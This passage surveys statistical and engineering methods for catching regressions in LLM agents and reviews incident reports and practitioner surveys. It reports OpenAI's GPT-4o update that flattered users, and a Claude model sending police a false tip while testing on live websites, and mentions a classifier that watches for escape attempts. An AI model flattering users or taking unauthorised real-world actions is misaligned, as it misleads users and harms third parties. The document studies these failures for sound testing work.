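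Such margins are rare in published work. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with a margin set in advance. In Singh's own comparison of two compression methods on 1,000 maths problems, the scores differed by 0.58 points, but the two methods received different verdicts on 17.7% of the problems. Showing that the methods were within two points of each other would have taken 2,730 problems.

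Singh's test requires the difference to be small in both directions, but a release needs only a limit on how much worse the candidate may be. The formula behind the 2,730 suits the one-sided test. If the two methods were truly equal, a two-sided test with that sample size would have about 60% power, not the 80% Singh gives.

The choice of margin is a business decision, not a statistical one. Any margin also allows slow decline. With 1,030 tasks and a three-point margin, a candidate that is two points worse passes about one time in five. If several such candidates passed in a row, each compared with a slightly worse baseline, the total decline would be serious. The team should therefore sometimes compare the newest version with one from several months ago.

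### Stopping early

Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows a check after every task. It compares how well two hypotheses fit the results so far and stops when one fits better by a set margin.

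For the shop, one hypothesis is that the versions are equal, so that half of the changed verdicts are losses. The other is a three-point fall. If 15% of tasks change verdict, that means 9% losses and 6% gains, so 60% of the changed verdicts are losses. After L losses and G gains, the running score is

Λ = L × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + G × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.182 L − 0.223 G.

The shop accepts a 5% risk of passing a candidate that is three points worse than the baseline and a 20% risk of failing one that is equal to it, and it uses these risks to set the limits.

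| Running score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| ln(0.05 / 0.80) = −2.77 or lower | Pass |
| Between −2.77 and 1.56 | Continue, or inconclusive if no tasks remain |
| ln(0.95 / 0.20) = 1.56 or higher | Fail |

With 14 losses and 8 gains, the score is 0.77, so the result from the shop's 200 tasks is inconclusive. On average, the test would take about 620 tasks if the versions were equal and 440 if the candidate were three points worse, compared with about 1,030 for the fixed test. A single run can still take longer than the fixed test.

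Bhardwaj applies the SPRT to a single agent to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The paper reports an average of 52 runs for a healthy agent and 34 for a degraded one, but its own formulas give about 54 for both, which is still roughly half the runs a fixed-size test would need.

Early stopping is safe only if the tasks come in random order. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, replayed finished benchmarks as if each had stopped early. When they took the cheapest quarter of τ-bench's customer-service tasks first, they cut the cost to 11.5% of the full set's but missed whole areas of the benchmark. A decision forced at that point was wrong in four of five comparisons where one agent was truly more than five points better.

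Their own method makes no decision until it has results from a proportional share of each group of tasks. If 100 tasks fall into groups of 50, 30 and 20, a decision after 20 tasks requires at least 10, 6 and 4 results from the three groups. The method then promotes the new agent, rejects it, continues testing or abstains. On three benchmarks, 15% to 25% of the tasks were enough to meet the researchers' targets, which allowed a quarter of comparisons to stay undecided. SWE-bench Verified required 90% of its tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller related benchmark, too many comparisons were still undecided after 95%.

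The low figures probably don't apply to ordinary releases. The study compared different agents from public leaderboards, and many of them had very different scores. On AppWorld, the benchmark that needed only 15%, 128 of the 153 pairs differed by more than five points. A candidate usually scores much closer to its baseline. The study also counted a decision as correct if it matched the result of the full benchmark, which can itself be wrong.

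### Critical groups and many measures

A large fall in a small group of tasks can stay within the overall margin because results on the other tasks mask it. The shop should therefore set separate limits for groups in which a failure is expensive, and write enough tasks for each. If 30% of gift-card tasks change verdict between the baseline and the candidate, about 40 gift-card tasks are enough to detect a 20-point fall in their pass rate.

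Some failures need an absolute limit instead of a comparison with the baseline. If the candidate never refunds a stranger in 60 varied attempts, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

More measures also mean more false alarms. If the team tests 20 independent measures for a significant fall at the 5% level, an unchanged agent will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Holm's method, which *AgentAssay* uses, controls this risk. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. However, this correction also makes the test miss more real falls.

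Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if a candidate must pass all of them. With ten such tests, a candidate that is worse than the baseline by more than the margin in any group still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a candidate as good as the baseline passes all ten only 11% of the time. A team can therefore set strict limits for only a few groups, and should use the other measures to decide which trajectories to read.

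### Reusing the same tasks

When a team tests several versions on the same tasks and picks the one with the highest score, it tends to pick one that got lucky. On the shop's 200 tasks, chance alone could easily move a score by 1.7 points between runs. If the team tried 20 equally good prompts, the highest score would be about three points above the average. Scoring the winning prompt on fresh runs would remove that false gain.

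They would not remove another problem. Developers read the failed tasks and write instructions to fix them, so the prompt comes to suit those 200 tasks better than it suits new requests. The usual remedy is to develop on one set of tasks and keep another for release decisions. Each decision still reveals a little about the second set, so the team should regularly replace some of its tasks, for example with recent customer conversations.

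### Testing several changes

A release often contains several changes. The table compares ways of testing five of them, assuming that each version runs once on 200 tasks.

| Design | Versions | Runs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against all five changes together | 2 | 400 | The joint effect only |
| One change at a time | 6 | 1,200 | Each change's effect on the baseline, but no interactions |
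| Quarter fraction | 8 | 1,600 | Each change's effect, if no two changes interact |
| Half fraction | 16 | 3,200 | Each effect and all ten interactions between pairs, if no three or more changes interact |
| Full factorial | 32 | 6,400 | All effects and interactions |

Testing one change at a time wastes data, because each run of a changed version provides information about only one change. A full factorial tests every combination of changes, so each change is present in half of the runs. For the same total number of runs, the standard error of each effect is about 40% smaller. However, the factorial estimate is an average over all combinations of the other changes, so it matches the effect on the baseline only if the changes don't interact.

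Fractional designs save money by leaving out combinations, but this makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Suppose the shop has a new retriever, prompt and model, and tests four of the eight combinations. The new model has no effect. The new retriever and prompt are each harmless alone, but together they lower the success rate from 70% to 62%.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% |
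| New retriever and prompt | 62% |
| New retriever and model | 70% |
| New prompt and model | 70% |

The two versions with the new model average 70% and the two without it average 66%, but this four-point difference comes entirely from the other two changes. Testing such a small fraction of the possible combinations is suitable only for screening many changes that probably don't interact.

Interactions also take more tasks to measure precisely than average effects do. With two changes and four versions, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of each change's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many tasks. For the release decision, the shop only needs to compare the baseline with the exact combination it plans to ship. The larger designs are worth running when that combination fails and nobody knows why, or when the team wants to choose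 among combinations.

### Running fewer tasks

Tasks that both versions always pass or both always fail don't affect McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing questions whose verdict is unlikely to change, and they cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. This makes sense for compressed models, whose answers change mainly where the original model had low confidence. Removing such tasks is riskier for agents, because a new prompt can make an agent fail a task it has never failed before, such as the identity check.

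The best production evidence on shorter tests comes from Meta, where She and Lin looked for ways to shorten the three-hour, 519-question benchmark for the company's data-analysis agent. They designed shorter tests using the first 287 of their 574 recorded passes and checked them on the last 287. The table gives the average error in estimating the full score from about 200 questions.

| Method | Average error, points |
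|---|---|
| Reuse old verdicts for questions with stable results | 4.62 |
| Random questions | 1.79 |
| Fixed questions, spread evenly over the range of difficulty | 1.40 |
| Adaptive test that models several abilities | 1.03 |

The adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far and predicts the verdicts on the rest. But Meta deployed the fixed questions because they can run in parallel and allow a question-by-question comparison between versions. The fixed questions also worked for five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points. Reusing old verdicts did worse than choosing questions at random, which suggests that the verdicts on supposedly stable questions change often enough to affect the results.

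The study did not measure missed regressions, and detecting a change in a score is harder than estimating the score. If 15% of questions change verdict, a plain paired test on all 519 has an 80% or better chance of detecting a fall only if the fall is at least about 4.2 points. With 200 questions, the fall must be at least about 6.8 points. A short test is therefore suited to daily checks for large problems, but it can't replace the full comparison before a release.

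Another way to save runs is to start with the tasks the change is most likely to have broken. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divided the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified into 52 or 60 groups, so that a coding agent behaved similarly on the issues within each group. After a change of prompt or model, the method runs the new version on one to four issues from each group. It then uses the new results and patterns in the agent's logs to rank the groups by how likely the agent's performance on them is to have got worse. Across four changes, the ranking was 8% to 49% better than a random order at putting the affected groups near the top.

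The random order is a weak comparison because it ignores the results of the runs that *CASPER* has already made. Those runs cover four issues from each of 60 groups, or 240 issues in total, almost half the benchmark. Ranking the groups by how many of those runs failed might do nearly as well as *CASPER*. With only one issue per group, *CASPER*'s advantage over a random order was 8% to 34%.

One of the prompt changes raised the share of solved issues from 37.8% to 62.4%, yet 12 of the 60 groups got worse. The overall gain seems to have masked these regressions, though some of them were probably due to chance. Half of the groups had only about five issues, each version ran once, and Muse and colleagues counted any increase in failures as a regression. They had also formed the groups so that the old version solved nearly all or nearly none of the issues in each, and a group with a perfect score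 cannot improve. If an unchanged agent solves each of five issues 95% of the time, it will fail at least one of them in 23% of runs. A team should rerun both versions on all the tasks in such a group before treating it as a regression.

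## What incident reports and practitioner surveys show

Companies sometimes publish accounts of regressions that passed their tests and reached users. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. It covers three changes to the harness of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that each made it worse for some users.

### Three changes to Claude Code

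| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Results before release | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits | Users complained |
| Deletion of old reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests | Users complained, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause |
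| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | No regression in several weeks of testing | Engineers ran more tests while investigating complaints |

The changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems.

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find and change, but most people stayed on medium, and after five weeks the company made high the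 default again.

The tests had detected this regression, but Anthropic released the change anyway because it thought users would prefer the speed. Offline tests can measure both sides of such a trade-off but can't establish which matters more to users. Anthropic does not say how large the regression was, so it is unclear whether a non-inferiority test with a sensible margin would have blocked the change.

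### A fault that began with the second message

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. A cache makes this cheap while a session is active, but the cached input expires when the user stops for a while. The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned after more than an hour, by having the harness delete the old reasoning once and then continue as normal.

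A bug deleted the agent's old reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says the problem was missed partly because it arose only under a rare condition. It doesn't describe the tests, but probably few of them resumed a session after an idle hour. Even a test that did so would have passed if it sent only one message after the pause, because the deletion was intended at that point.

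A component test could have caught the fault without calling a model. It would use scripted replies and a simulated clock. The test would move the clock forward 61 minutes, send three messages, and check that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first reply. In the faulty version, that reasoning would be missing. A whole-system test could also have caught the fault if a task included a long pause and a later step that depended on an earlier decision. That test would be less reliable, since the agent might work out the reason for the decision again from the code and still succeed.

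Long pauses are routine for some users. In a blog post about the incident, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions of this kind and estimated that more prompting went into them than into new ones. Willison is an enthusiastic developer, not a typical customer, but usage records would probably have shown how common such sessions were. Other test sets probably omit them too, because people who write tasks naturally start each one in a fresh session. The shop's tasks should include a customer who comes back the next day.

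Two unrelated changes made the fault harder to find. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and also suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version missed it. Anthropic's staff used a complete agent every day, but it often differed from the one their customers used. The company has promised that more staff will use the exact public build.

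Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic does not report a false-alarm rate.

### One line in the system prompt

The third change is much like the shop's instruction to keep replies under a hundred words. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no regression, and the company released this instruction with the new model.

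While investigating complaints, Anthropic engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when one line was included, and Anthropic removed that line in its next release.

Any test of a prompt has to run the model, so the two rounds of tests differed mainly in their tasks. Whole-system tests cannot detect a fault that none of their tasks triggers.

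The first set may also have contained suitable tasks but too few of them. Detecting a three-point fall can take about a thousand tasks, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it used or how uncertain the 3% figure is. That figure comes from one of several evaluations, so it could be due to chance, but this is less likely because both models did worse on the same evaluation. Anthropic also says that the line hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't publish the separate scores needed to calculate an interaction.

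The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will also gradually release any change that might make the agent less capable.

### An update that users preferred

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update retrained the model rather than changing an agent's harness, but OpenAI was unusually open about what each kind of test had shown. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

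The offline evaluations had generally looked good, but no evaluation that could affect the launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the model based on the users' response.

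That A/B test was a weak check on this update because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added those same ratings to the model's training. A model trained to earn approval will probably score well on approval, even if its advice has become worse. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

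The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI suspects that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the changes interacted, but OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no results for the separate changes. The failure wasn't due to testing the changes only separately, because OpenAI had also evaluated the combined model before release, but those evaluations didn't measure sycophancy.

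OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. The expert testers' unease seems more persuasive in hindsight than it could have at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and without that figure nobody can judge how reliable such doubts are.

### Faults in the serving system

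In the summer of 2025, customers complained about Claude's answers, although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server would probably get the same server for the next one, so some people had constant trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

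When the fault affected only 0.8% of requests, it could lower an average score by at most 0.8 points on tasks that take one request each. If 15% of verdicts change between runs, reliably detecting a drop that small takes about 14,500 tasks. Even a pre-release test that large would have missed the fault unless its requests passed through the same faulty routing. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

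The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. This check is easy to run and doesn't depend on the task, but someone has to think of the symptom first.

A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for an error that sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a faster method of finding the most probable tokens. The repair therefore made the output worse, which the monotonicity condition set out by Chen and colleagues rules out. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their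 debugging tools. A component test would have needed production settings to find it.

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the outcome would count such a run as a success, even though the user had to wait longer or watch the agent go wrong. Releasing each change to small groups first did not reveal the faults either.

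### A collection of 150 incidents

Individual incidents can't show which kinds of failure are common. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) sorted 150 incidents by where the failure began.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An outdated or mismatched search index (16) |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers based on irrelevant passages (12) |
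| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that holds up everything else (10) |
| Orchestration, the code that directs the steps | 28 | Endless retries (9) |
| Integration, the exchange of data between parts | 24 | Data of the wrong type (8) |

The researchers took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies. They included an incident only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, someone had documented the cause, and the failure had affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. Because the incidents were selected this way, the figures may not hold for agents in general, and they can't show how often failures involve several components rather than one.

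Two people coded the incidents, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. This was after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it overstates how well two people working separately would agree.

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing plausible but wrong output. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average is probably longer, because the collection cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

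In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new embedding model, but the old model still embedded customers' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The agent wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

Paul and Nandy argue that monitoring individual components can't detect this kind of failure, which is true of the monitoring they describe, since it tracks only response times, error rates and whether each part is running. A component test of the retriever's quality, like the shop's 400 questions with marked passages, would almost certainly have found it. Their own remedy, an automatic check that average similarity stays above 0.62, also examines the retriever's output. The company's problem was that nobody ran such a check after the job.

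Some of these failures can occur without a new release. In eight incidents, a change to a tool's data format broke the system, which can happen when an outside supplier updates its service. A team that runs tests only when it changes its own code won't notice such a failure until customers do, so it should also run them on a schedule and after every change to the data.

At least one of the incidents is doubtful as described. Paul and Nandy write that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed between a Python program and a TypeScript program, and then failed a check for exact equality. Both languages normally store the two numbers as the same value, so the check should have succeeded unless the programs compared them as text. The error doesn't affect the totals much, but it suggests that they did not verify every cause.

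### Why incidents can't rank the tests

Paul and Nandy don't report which tests each system had passed. That information would be hard to interpret anyway, because a change that fails a blocking test normally doesn't ship. Nearly every regression that reaches users has therefore passed all the blocking tests, however good those tests are.

Suppose a company makes 100 harmful changes in a year. Its component tests stop 70, its whole-system tests stop 20 of the remaining 30, and ten reach users. An outsider sees ten incidents that both kinds of test missed. Another company might stop only 40 of its 100 harmful changes and have 60 incidents, but the report of each incident would look the same as the first company's.

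The first company couldn't easily compare its two kinds of test either. Component tests caught 70% of the harmful changes, and whole-system tests caught 67% of the harmful changes that the component tests had missed, so the two figures cover different sets of changes. For a fair comparison, the company would have to run both kinds of test on every candidate, even those that had failed one. It would also have to find out which of the blocked changes were really harmful, since some would be false alarms. No company discussed here has published these results.

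Published incidents are also a biased sample. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their accounts after many customers had complained in public, and a regression that few people noticed would rarely get a detailed report. Companies have a reason to present their mistakes favorably, too. Still, the accounts are good evidence that a given kind of test can miss a particular kind of fault, and a team can use them to look for the same gap in its own tests.

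### How teams test their agents

Surveys give a rough idea of which tests teams use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. It is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had one in production or a pilot.

The figure for human evaluation comes from only 31 respondents, so the true share among similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Respondents were asked which methods were "currently integrated into your system" to give confidence in its output. They could choose several and were not asked which mattered most. Human evaluation would include both an expert who approves each action of a live agent and one who checks a new version before release. On the same question, 52% of respondents reported using LLM judges and 42% reported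 using fixed rules.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected results, and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, where experts had to write and label every example, which took months. Others adapted their agent to each client, so no single set of tasks would fit. These teams would have to create test tasks with expected results before they could run the offline comparison of baseline and candidate described in the previous section.

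Code repositories provide evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agents. Of these, 87.3% had ordinary software tests, but only 49.7% had any evaluation, benchmark or simulated attack that could test the agent's behaviour. Eight projects (5.1%) tested whether hostile text in a web page or file could take control of the agent.

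The researchers recorded only whether such tests existed, not whether they worked or how often anyone ran them. Some companies may also publish an agent's code but keep their evaluations private, which would make the true share higher. Even so, the Qwen Code project does not look unusual in having hundreds of software tests but none that measured how well the agent did its job.

LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, reports a similar figure in its survey *State of Agent Engineering*. In the survey, 52.4% of organisations ran offline evaluations on test sets and 37.3% evaluated live traffic. It probably attracted people who already care about testing, so the rates elsewhere may be lower.

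Many teams start with much less formal testing. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which a developer tries the system and judges whether it seems right. One, who was developing a writing assistant, ran the same prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud and recorded marks out of ten in a spreadsheet. Thirteen used some kind of automated test, but only three used an LLM judge.

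The title refers to a problem participants described after collecting results. They knew that the product had failed but not whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was responsible, so they didn't know what to fix. Component tests are useful for finding which part failed. One participant's related solution was to link every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test would show what had stopped working. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and tools for tracing an agent's steps have become more common since.

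van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models rather than a sign of bad practice. The GPT-4o case supports them to a degree, since the experts' impressions were the only warning that OpenAI had. But a vibe check is poorly suited to detecting a three-point regression, because nobody can notice so small a difference by trying a few examples.

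### Failures after testing

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 people by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year.

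This does not mean that 61% of tested features fail, or that the tests miss 61% of regressions. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is

1 − (1 − q)^n,

where n is the number of releases and q is the chance that any one of them passes its tests and then fails a customer. For a company with weekly releases, 61% corresponds to a q of about 1.8%. For a company with four releases a year, it corresponds to about 21%. The survey results as Plumb reports them don't include the number of releases, and don't separate component tests from whole-system tests.

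Respondents were also asked whether their organisations would let agents change production systems based on automated evaluations alone. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 56% already allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb sees this as a real shift towards caution. However, different groups of volunteers answered the two surveys, and such a large change in one month is probably due at least partly to who chose to answer.

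### Replacing only the model

A later VentureBeat survey, from October 2026, is more directly relevant to component changes. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of respondents, all from companies with at least 100 employees, had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of these, 55% said the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

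In VentureBeat's survey, 70% of respondents who had replaced a model said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found it almost as easy as changing a setting. Respondents judged performance themselves, and VentureBeat did not ask which parts they had to rework. The new models may also have been cheaper ones that companies expected to be slightly worse. Still, the extra work suggests that a model's general ability is not all that matters. If it were, companies could choose a replacement from public benchmarks and would seldom need weeks to make it fit.

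Marshall's interviewees give a plausible reason. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, said that engineers adapt their software to the model they start with, and a new model may behave differently. Box now tests models and harnesses together. PayPal also had to repeat its fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a company's own work, for each new model, and decided to do less of it. At least one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break workflows built around the old model's behaviour.

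## Shadow runs, staged rollout and live experiments

A candidate can pass every offline test and still fail with real customers. Companies therefore add live test stages, which are more realistic but riskier.

| Stage | Requests | Do customers see the candidate's replies? | Can the candidate change real records? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Written or simulated | No | No | How closely the tasks resemble real use |
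| Shadow run | Copies of real requests | No | No | How customers would respond, and what would follow from changed records |
| Canary | A small share of traffic | Yes | Yes | Very rare failures and small differences |
| A/B test | A larger random share | Yes | Yes | Effects that come later or that nobody measures |

### Shadow runs

A shadow run exposes the candidate to misspelt product names, half-finished sentences and complaints about three orders at once, without anyone having to think of them first.

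Only the baseline's replies reach the customer, so the comparison works best for the first message of a conversation. Suppose the candidate asks for an order number, while the baseline finds the order from the customer's email address. The customer's next message will respond to the baseline's reply. The shop can give the candidate the baseline's conversation at every turn, which tests each reply separately but hides mistakes that build up over several turns. The shop can also let the candidate keep its own history, but the customer's messages will soon stop fitting that history. Neither method shows whether the candidate's question would have annoyed the customer.

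Changing records cause a similar problem. If the baseline refunds an order before the candidate looks it up, the candidate sees a refunded order and correctly does nothing. A fair comparison needs a snapshot of the records from the moment the message arrived.

There is little evidence on how many faults a shadow run catches that offline tests miss. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured this for a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They planted faults in new versions of the arm's skills and tested those versions first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. In the shadow stage that followed, the old version controlled the arm while the new one received the same input. The table gives the average number of detections per repetition of the experiment.

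| Fault | Found in the sandbox | Found only in the shadow stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards breaking a policy | 24 | 17 |
| Timeouts | 18 | about 7 (inferred from the totals) |
| Weaker recovery from failure | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable retries | 0 | 8 |

The sandbox accounted for 60% of detections and the shadow stage for 40%. Qin and colleagues also estimated that skipping the shadow stage would have raised unsafe activations from 0% to 6.2% and lowered task success only slightly, from 67.7% to 67.2%.

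The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to LLM agents, because the researchers chose the faults and the "live" input in the shadow stage was also simulated. A more thorough sandbox would have left fewer faults to find in the shadow stage. The types of fault are more informative, because the unstable retries appeared only under the timing of the shadow stage. An offline test of the shop's agent could miss a fault that occurs only when the order system is slow.

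### Tools that write, send or pay

A candidate in a shadow run must not act on the world. If it can issue real refunds, some customers will be paid twice. Tools that only read can usually run as normal, but the harness has to block or simulate any tool that writes, sends or pays.

Blocking a tool call outright is safe but ends the useful part of the test, because the candidate then responds to an error it would not meet in real use. A simulated result lets the run continue, as long as later results agree with it. For example, after a simulated refund of $40, the order lookup has to show the refund. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation layer of this kind at the digital bank Nubank, used to test agents on simulated customers. Tools that change records return made-up results in the real format, while searches of the knowledge base may stay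 live. This setup does not test the bank's own software, its delays or any lasting changes to records.

Written instructions prevent harmful actions less reliably than a technical block does. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests. In one test, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

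The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

The instructions listed forbidden actions but omitted the one that caused trouble. It is safer for the harness to list permitted actions and block everything else. For a web agent, it could allow only requests that read a page. That would stop most form submissions, although some sites change records when a visitor follows a link.

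Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier the company uses to look for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, since the model was using the internet as intended. Because a classifier can also miss things, a dummy refund tool that cannot pay anyone is a more reliable way to prevent real refunds.

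### From candidate to permanent version

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a release sequence for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. The sequence suits changes made by people just as well.

| State | What happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The team freezes the proposed version | |
| Audit-passed | The version passes fresh offline tests and fixed checks, such as which tools it may use | The baseline stays |
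| Canary | The version runs with limited traffic, tools, data and spending | The team contains it and restores the baseline |
| Committed | The version becomes permanent after meeting the canary criteria | |

The audit requires a worthwhile gain on at least one main measure and non-inferiority on every protected one. It also checks the grader against a more trustworthy reference, such as human reviewers. In Lonkar's simulations, a grader that overrated new versions by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale led to at least one harmful acceptance in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. With the check, no harmful acceptances occurred. However, even with 5,000 test results and 5,000 calibration results per measure, the method rejected between 24% and 47% of good candidates. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

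Before the canary starts, the team has to write down what will stop it and who can stop it. Lonkar's suggested measures include task success, tool errors, delays, policy violations and transfers to staff. The shop might stop the canary after the first refund to the wrong person, or when complaints exceed a set limit. If the team checks the results every morning, it needs a sequential test rather than an ordinary one. The candidate must not change during the canary, or the team will no longer be observing the version that passed the audit.

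For an agent that changes records, Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or an approval mode may work better than an ordinary canary. In approval mode, a person confirms each action before it happens. The shop could use approval mode for refunds and let the candidate answer delivery questions on its own.

### How many sessions a canary needs

Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic, according to Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. A share that small limits the damage but also slows the discovery of rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

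1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the shop has 100,000 sessions a month, so that a 5% canary gets about 167 a day.

| Failure rate | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one | Days at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 180 |

These figures assume that someone notices every failure. If only one affected customer in five complains and nothing else reveals the failure, each figure is about five times as large.

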